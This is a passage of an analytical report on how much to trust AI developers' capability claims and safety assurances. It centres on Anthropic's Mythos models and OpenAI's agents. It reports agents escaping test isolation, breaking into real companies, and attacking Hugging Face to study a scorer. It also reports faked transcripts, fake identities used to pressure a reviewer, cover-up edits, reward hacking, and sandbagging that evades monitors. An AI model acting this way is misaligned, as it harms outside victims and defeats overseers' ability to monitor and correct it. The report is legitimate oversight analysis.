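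His other objections are harder to answer. Anthropic claimed 421 repaired flaws on its dashboard, more than twice as many as the ledger listed. Fewer than a tenth of the 26,153 findings had reached the people who could fix them. Anthropic says this is because people need time to check and repair each flaw, and that some maintainers asked it to slow down. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that by September Mythos had improved software security much less than the number of findings suggests.

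### Better aligned and more dangerous

The system card says Mythos Preview is the best-aligned model Anthropic has released, but also that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". It compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that climbers can choose to avoid a mountain, whereas people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane.

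An example with invented figures shows how both of Anthropic's statements can be true. Suppose an older model does something harmful in 10 of every million tasks, and a newer one in only 4. If people trust the newer model with five times as many tasks, it will cause twice as many harmful incidents as the older one did. Each incident may also be worse, because the newer model can do more damage. A reader who hears only "best-aligned" would expect fewer incidents.

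The rating of "very low" came from a separate document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It considers how likely the model is to attempt something seriously harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It concentrates on ways a model could tamper with the organisation using it, for example by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic admitted finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it thought acceptable for this model but not for much more capable ones.

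On 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risks low, and that it believed it had an achievable path to doing so. Three days later, it narrowed that assurance to the kinds of failure it had already seen in Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had seen some worrying behaviour from early versions of Claude Mythos. A tester asked one to break out of a sandbox and send a message. It did, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. In a few cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic found no clear attempts at concealment by the final version. Zvi notes in *Claude Mythos* that the company was mostly careful to report aligned behaviour without claiming that the model itself was aligned. He was confident that Anthropic had judged this model correctly, but was becoming less confident "fast".

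### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it described as only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Mythos 5 and two other models had each gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents affected three organisations. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported a break-in by its own models. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed anything.

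In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing company, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security firm's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

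The models used basic, well-known methods, and none of the break-ins required the leap in ability that sceptics disputed. Discounting the April claims about exploits would therefore not have lowered anyone's estimate of this risk.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. It took some comfort from the research model, its most recent, which was the only one to stop when it recognised a real target.

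On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of this account. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their written reasoning. Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to read the outputs as coming from a real system.

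Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing. The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because the model continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A second search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

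The July explanation suited Anthropic because an open internet connection is much easier to fix than a model's judgement. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Zvi reproduces, the company also used a version of the explanation in a letter to Congress and later retracted it. A reader would have been right to discount the explanation in July and wait. But Anthropic's own investigation overturned it within six weeks, and the company published the evidence against itself.

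Some of the reassurance held up. In these four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the task, coordinated with each other or concealed what they had done. The tests also ran without the filters that protect its released products, and Anthropic says the filters on one of those products would have blocked the three main attacks. However, a newer kind of monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify it as involving nothing real.

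The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the episode was a problem in the supply chain for tests more than a set of separate model failures, since one company had built all four. Better isolation would have prevented the damage, but it would not have changed how the models behaved once they were online, and AISI's tests produced similar behaviour without Irregular's mistake.

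### AISI's test in July

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's disclosure, AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

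In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

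Most of the 17 actions belonged to one long sequence by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the actions are not 17 independent pieces of evidence. The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' hacking filters and not told the models to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to think the exercise had no legitimate solution. But Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

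AISI's findings also limit the reassurance Anthropic gave in September. Anthropic wrote that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions, but this referred only to the four incidents in its own tests. In AISI's test, when someone publicly challenged the suspicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic said it would assess those transcripts separately. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

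### Whether the incidents refute "best-aligned"

None of these incidents involved Mythos Preview, so they can't directly refute what Anthropic said about it in April. "Best-aligned" was a comparison with the company's earlier models on the measures then available. A model can rank first in that comparison and still behave badly in a situation the tests left out, and Anthropic had never tested the kind of situation in which these attacks happened. The claim may well have been true, but readers could learn little from it about how often the model would do something harmful.

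The incidents are stronger evidence against assuming that each new model will be better aligned than the last. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 an outlier on tests of the behaviours behind the incidents, and could not find a single cause. The lower rate suggests progress, but 30% is still high, and Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world.

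The "very low" rating held up less well than the "best-aligned" claim. Anthropic (2026) initially described the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "low" in the summary of its system card, then corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the rest of the document. In September, it raised the rating to "low" in the card for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The rating refers to catastrophic harm, which none of the break-ins caused, so they did not prove the earlier rating false. The size of the increase is also hard to judge because neither rating has a number attached. Still, the company's own estimate moved in the direction that someone who had doubted the assurance would have expected.

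The evaluation group METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to Zvi's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Under a separate agreement, METR is to investigate the break-ins, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is not part of that investigation. Until METR publishes its findings, the explanation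 of why the models acted as they did in Anthropic's tests comes mainly from Anthropic.

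## OpenAI's agents: the Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic searched its test records because OpenAI had just disclosed a much larger break-in by OpenAI's models. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. About six weeks after disclosing this, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and called it the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world.

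### What OpenAI had said before the break-in

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, set two thresholds for hacking ability. A model rated High can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promised to protect such a model against misuse before releasing it, and against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. A model rated Critical can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified which safeguards and security controls would be good enough.

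In April 2025, fifteen months before the break-in, OpenAI also warned that a model able to act alone for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes layered security controls and a plan for responding to AI safety incidents. It also assures readers that "environments are continuously monitored". That passage is mostly about protecting models and data from theft, so it does not promise that a test environment could contain a skilled hacker.

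OpenAI made two narrower statements about monitoring in March 2026. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the company had a system that read its internal coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI also studied whether models could disguise their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working, and concluded that this ability was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk" to monitoring.

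All of these statements may have been accurate, but someone who read them would probably have expected OpenAI to notice if its agents spent several days attacking another company.

### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking and relied on isolation to contain them. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

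Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's technical report, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents had built the board inside a shared service meant only for installing software.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to join the attack, despite recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

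The agents also divided up the work. One made itself coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others.

OpenAI and the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, explain the motive for the attack differently. OpenAI reports that the agents were looking for solutions online. The investigators found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task, so they no longer needed the answers. The agents expected the automated scorer to read their records and reject an answer obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

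Removing answers from the internet would help prevent a repeat if the agents wanted to copy them, but not if they wanted to fool whoever checks their work. The investigators' version seems better supported, because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers carried on. OpenAI's report also describes attempts to deceive the automated graders, though it found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive people.

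The two accounts also differ on whether that deception worked. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully faked small parts by making it look as though the agents had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two groups may be counting different things, but it isn't safe to assume that every transcript was accurate.

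#### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to the police, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had received several warnings by then:

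| Date in 2026 | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and unauthorised internet access | In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
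| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated, and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Eleven days after they got out, separate activity inside OpenAI set off the alert that finally led the company to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed earlier signs and failed to act on them.

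### What the agents could do

The break-in is better evidence of ability than a benchmark score, because Hugging Face had no reason to advertise OpenAI's products and described the attack before anyone knew which company's models were behind it. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a weekend of automated activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI adds that the agents went from running code on one machine to administrative control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Sceptics who thought AI hacking worked only in staged demonstrations underestimated these systems.

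OpenAI's wider conclusions still need a discount. In its report, OpenAI calls the incident a "critical shift in the security landscape" and says the agents attacked hardened systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, but they started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet. OpenAI had also given some of the agents far more computing power for reasoning than its customers can use, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. The incident therefore shows what a large group of well-resourced agents can do, but it is weaker evidence of what a single agent in an ordinary product can do.

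The agents had also become more capable in ways OpenAI did not intend. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems had become more common, and that training had sometimes rewarded the model for this. One agent, which had to recreate a program it was not supposed to see, found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for a correct answer. A high score can therefore overstate how well a model does the intended work and understate how well it gets round restrictions.

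### What the break-in showed about OpenAI's safeguards

The monitoring partly worked. It produced alerts in June and July, and staff quickly traced the first to the right test. But they decided the test could continue, and the people who needed to know about the message board did not find out. Outsiders can learn little from a company's assurance that it monitors its systems unless they also know who reads the alerts and whether those people will stop valuable work.

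Layered controls can also provide less protection when they share a point of failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three controls fails one time in 20. All three will fail together only once in 8,000 times if their failures are independent. But if they all depend on one service, an agent that takes it over may defeat all three, and the chance of them failing together rises to one in 20. OpenAI likewise wrote that each security objective needs several independent controls. Sharing between agents made things worse too, because hundreds of them could use whatever one discovered.

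OpenAI's main reassurance is that its products have protections that these tests lacked. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, it found that adding the standard instructions and software from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. A separate reviewing model would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These findings are plausible, but OpenAI produced them itself, after it knew what to look for. They also concern the products customers use, whereas the harm in July came from a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. An outsider estimating f, the chance that safeguards fail, therefore needs one figure for OpenAI's products and another for the models it runs internally.

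OpenAI was fairly direct about the behaviour, describing the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", whereas Anthropic at first blamed its own incidents mainly on operational mistakes. OpenAI also gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning. It invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, so a planned two-day visit became six days.

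Even so, the investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI set its dates and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free computing credits, and they used about $400,000 worth. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. They also say some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

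The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's response or its planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. Only OpenAI has done this work for the July incident.

### What Astra can do

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, it claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two very different scores, depending on the harness (the software that connects a model to the games).

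| Model and harness | What the model keeps between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, standard harness | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% |
| Astra, the same harness with reasoning effort set to "none" | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories compressed | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 7.8% |

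ARC Prize considers both of Astra's scores valid and will report both. The standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, which makes it the right one for comparisons. The other setup shows what a model can do with features its maker designed for it. OpenAI says its settings better match real-world performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made the case for them five weeks before Astra's launch, so the company did not invent the argument to excuse a disappointing result.

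The comparison with Sol was misleading. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote explaining that Astra used OpenAI's harness. OpenAI had already tested Sol with the same settings, as the title of its July post shows. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison spread widely and that TNW's own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat. On the standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, not nearly thirteen times, as the table implies.

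That is still a very large improvement. A reader who halved OpenAI's figure would have expected about 50%, which is lower than Astra's score under the stricter conditions. ARC Prize also found that, with OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer moves than a typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work.

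OpenAI's claim that Astra is the world's most intelligent model has weaker support. In the company's own table, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, behind three Anthropic models, the best of which scored 65.7. Astra led on many individual tests, including most of those for computer use and hacking.

Three days after the launch, OpenAI said it had reached another goal, an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI also reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim, since an intern can need help. But a success rate that includes tasks where people intervened does not show how often the system could do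 the work alone, and mistakes have more time to accumulate over several days than over one. The claim deserves a heavier discount than the ARC-AGI-3 score because OpenAI chose the definition, did the measuring and supplied the researchers who intervened.

### Astra's "Critical" rating

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. Tested without the usual safeguards, it got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%. The lower score makes Astra look like a less complete hacker, but its lead over Sol was wider than on the older test.

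The rating triggered OpenAI's promise in the Preparedness Framework to halt development until it had specified adequate standards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists new measures, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved models, monitoring of every agent's full activity, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. The overview does not identify the written standard for Critical models that these measures meet. The measures may be good, but outsiders can't tell from them whether OpenAI kept this promise.

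OpenAI also restricted the public version, which will review code for weaknesses but refuses to build a working attack, even to demonstrate a flaw. OpenAI planned to loosen these limits within weeks for defenders in a programme called Daybreak. As with Mythos, restrictions meant to limit misuse also keep most customers from checking the claims about the model's hacking ability.

### Whether Astra was better aligned

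OpenAI supported its claim about alignment with a test based on the July break-in. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task will attack something other than its permitted target. OpenAI's other tests, and one by AISI, had more mixed results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the permitted target in a hacking task | 48.2% | 0.0% |
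| OpenAI: caused unintended harm in computer tasks chosen to provoke it | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| OpenAI: flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
| AISI: completed an unrequested attack in a simulation, hacking filters off | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The improvement was smallest in the OpenAI test that most resembles everyday work, as it was in the company's earlier study of scheming. Halving serious misbehaviour is worthwhile, but someone who read only the launch announcement would have seen a fall from 48% to zero. OpenAI designed the test with that result after studying the July failure, and a model may do better on a test built around a known problem than on problems nobody has thought of yet.

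AISI published a contrary result on 28 September. It put a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated environment and found that the model attacked software that other systems depend on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were out of bounds. Astra completed such an attack nearly five times as often as Sol. The simulation harmed nobody, and customers do not get the model without its filters. Part of the gap may reflect skill, because a better hacker will finish more of the attacks it starts. But the higher completion rate matters to victims whatever its cause, and AISI had no model to sell. Its finding is a good reason not to generalise from OpenAI's 0%.

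### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. In Astra's system card, which Gizmodo quotes, OpenAI calls the change a "substantial decrease" and reports that telling Astra about a monitor could make it write down less of its reasoning. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

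Six months earlier, OpenAI had considered such control unlikely to be a major risk. Astra's results show how quickly an assurance about monitoring can go out of date, but they don't show that OpenAI was wrong at the time, because it had limited its judgement to current models and called for continued testing. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as writing that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring had "no good substitute now".

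The problem affects the alignment results too. OpenAI's monitors examine both reasoning and actions, so a model that reveals less in its reasoning may receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Suppose, using invented figures, that two models each misbehave seriously in 100 tasks. If monitors catch 80 cases from the older model and 40 from the newer one, the flags halve even though behavior hasn't improved. OpenAI saw the evasion mostly when it asked the model to evade monitoring, so detection probably falls less in ordinary work. Weaker detection also couldn't easily explain the results of tests that directly record whether a model attacked a forbidden target. Still, the halved flags are weaker evidence of better behavior than they would be if the newer model's reasoning were as easy to follow as Sol's.

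Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information repeatedly through the same layers of the network, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. Some outside experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that competitors would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

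### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also slowed its own work. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the break-in, along with models derived from it. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. Like Anthropic's partial pause, these measures were costly but followed a failure. OpenAI released Astra six days after the large run began.

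The stronger isolation still had gaps. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that even a compromised group of machines should have "minimal, if any, paths outward". On 20 September, however, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, which is much less serious than breaking into a company. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

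On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Less than four weeks before the report, OpenAI had presented staying within such limits as one of the original Astra's main strengths. Outsiders cannot check the tests, but the failure led OpenAI to shelve a product, so the reported result needs less of a discount than a good one would.

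## What the cases share and where they differ

The last column of the table below is a judgement about which kind of claim went further beyond the evidence. Other readers could reasonably fill in some rows differently.

| Case | Capability claim | What the evidence showed | Safety assurance | What the evidence showed | More inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Tesla: unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2025 | Now forecast for 2027 | Cruise and Waymo: fewer crashes than human drivers | Cruise filed a false crash report; insurers' researchers found that Waymo's cars crash less often | Capability at Tesla, assurance at Cruise, neither at Waymo |
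| Anthropic's forecasts and scaling policy | AI writing 90% of code within six months | 20% to 40% at most businesses four months after a later deadline | A pause if safeguards were not ready | Anthropic replaced the pledge in 2026 | Assurance, narrowly |
| Biological misuse | Models might give novices serious help | No clear gain in a laboratory trial, but better plans on paper | OpenAI: users "cannot cause severe harm" | AISI broke every set of safeguards it examined, some only after hours of work | Assurance, in its firmest form |
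| Scheming study | Models sometimes deceive deliberately | Held up under a strict standard, in artificial scenarios | Covert actions cut about thirtyfold | Deception cut 2.2-fold in realistic chats | Assurance |
| Claude Mythos | A leap in finding and exploiting flaws | Strong support for exploiting, weaker for finding | Best-aligned model, "very low" risk | A successor broke into real systems, and Anthropic later raised its rating to "low" | Too close to call |
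| OpenAI's agents and Astra | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% on the standard harness | Monitored environments; best-aligned model | Hugging Face detected the break-in first; AISI found Astra worse than Sol on one test | Assurance |

The two kinds of claim tended to go wrong in different ways. Capability claims were mostly wrong about timing or breadth. Tesla missed its dates, Amodei's coding forecast was more accurate for his own company than elsewhere, and Mythos's best exploit score depended on two flaws. The safety assurances often described a test accurately but gave too little information about what would happen outside it.

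Waiting may correct the first kind of error, because a late capability can still arrive, but it won't fix an assurance that never covered the conditions in which people use the system. A reader might therefore discount many capability forecasts by adding a delay instead of halving the claimed ability. For an assurance, it is more useful to ask which conditions the developer tested.

### Why the table cannot give a failure rate

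The table has more inflated assurances than inflated capability claims, but that does not show how often assurances fail in general. A safeguard failure may lead to a victim, an investigation and a headline, whereas there is usually nothing to report when a safeguard works. Developers publicise their own capability successes, which makes them much easier to find than safety successes.

Selective reporting can greatly distort how often assurances seem to fail. Suppose developers give 100 assurances and 90 are sound, and outsiders write about 80% of the failures and 5% of the successes. With these invented figures, the public record would contain eight failures and four or five successes. A reader of that record would conclude that nearly two thirds of assurances fail, when the true figure is one in ten.

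Some failures also go unnoticed, which biases the record in the other direction. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know until the company contacted them. The six cases also overlap. Five involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and AISI supplied outside evidence in three.

To measure a failure rate, someone would have to list assurances before knowing how they turned out, then check every one. The grading of companies' White House promises came close, but it could use only what the companies had published.

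### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have measured how a financial interest affects both kinds of claim. A drug company gains when a study finds that its drug works or has few side effects. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence network Cochrane, drew on 75 papers to compare manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding.

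| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable harm results | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |

A ratio above 1 means that sponsored studies reached the favourable outcome more often. The bias is consistent but modest. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

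The harm figure comes from only four papers, and its interval is wide. Sponsored studies could be anywhere from about a third less likely than others to report reassuring results on harm to nearly three times as likely. The review therefore doesn't show whether a profit motive distorts safety findings less than efficacy findings, equally, or much more. It supports neither a one-sided discount nor a heavier discount on safety assurances.

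Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). An AI developer's launch announcement sometimes differs from its system card in the same way, and a reader can remove part of the bias by reading the results directly. Checking the method may not remove the rest, because the sponsored studies looked no worse than the others on the usual measures of quality and were more often properly blinded.

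Drugs might do better in sponsored trials because companies choose to fund trials of their most promising drugs. To account for this, Tamar Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug still appeared more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Differences in trial design explained little of this gap, but unpublished results appeared to explain more. The gap also narrowed as rules requiring researchers to register trials in advance took effect.

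Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for AI developers. Their bias could well be larger, because drug companies answer to regulators and must register many of their trials, while AI developers mostly choose their own tests and decide which results to publish. Still, the medical figures are a reason not to assume that a financial interest makes a claim worthless.

### What should set the size of a discount

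The discount applied to a claim should depend on how readily the speaker would have made it if it were false. The chance of being caught matters most. Waymo published crash data that insurers' researchers could compare with their own, and ARC Prize tested Astra with its own harness. Both claims needed some adjustment, but neither was refuted.

An outside test helps only if it covers what the developer is claiming. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists AISI, METR and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the bodies that have tested the company's models. This sets Anthropic apart from a company that allows no outside testing, but readers cannot learn from a list of testers what the testers found or what result would have stopped a release.

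The cost to the developer also matters. Delaying a product or pausing training, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, is expensive, whereas a promise of future restraint costs nothing until it falls due. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. "Broke" may be too strong for a change the company announced openly, but the change mainly hurt the people who had relied on the promises.

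Spending is easier to assess than a statement of values. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that safety work took up about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one sampled week of July. The company measured this itself, and one week may not be typical. Outsiders can still compare the figure with later weeks and with other companies' figures, which they cannot do with a claim to put safety first.

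Admitting a fault also makes a source more credible, if the fault is specific and embarrassing. According to the investor news feed Webull, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its models' written reasoning had accidentally leaked into the calculation of training rewards, which can make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The company estimated that this affected at least 2.7% of training episodes for two models, and it aims to reduce that to below 0.1%. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have had little reason to publish the 2.7% estimate.

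The admission is weaker evidence for the reassurance that came with it. Anthropic also concluded that the benefits of its current models outweigh the risks it had identified. That conclusion depends on the company's own weighing of the two, which readers cannot repeat.

Some admissions also serve the speaker. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei accepts that AI companies, including Anthropic, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He calls this the most accurate criticism of them and says people should be making it instead of complaining about messaging and marketing. The concession is probably sincere, and a cure for cancer would indeed persuade people better than a promise of one. But the concession also draws critics' attention away from whether the company's statements can be trusted.

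### What Anthropic told investors

Legal liability gives a company another reason to be careful. Under American securities law, investors can sue a company over a material misstatement or omission in its share prospectus without proving intent to deceive. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. It raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI has no prospectus to compare with Anthropic's yet. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027.

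Anthropic qualified both its capability claims and its safety assurances in the prospectus. It said Claude had "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", but told investors not to expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* points out.

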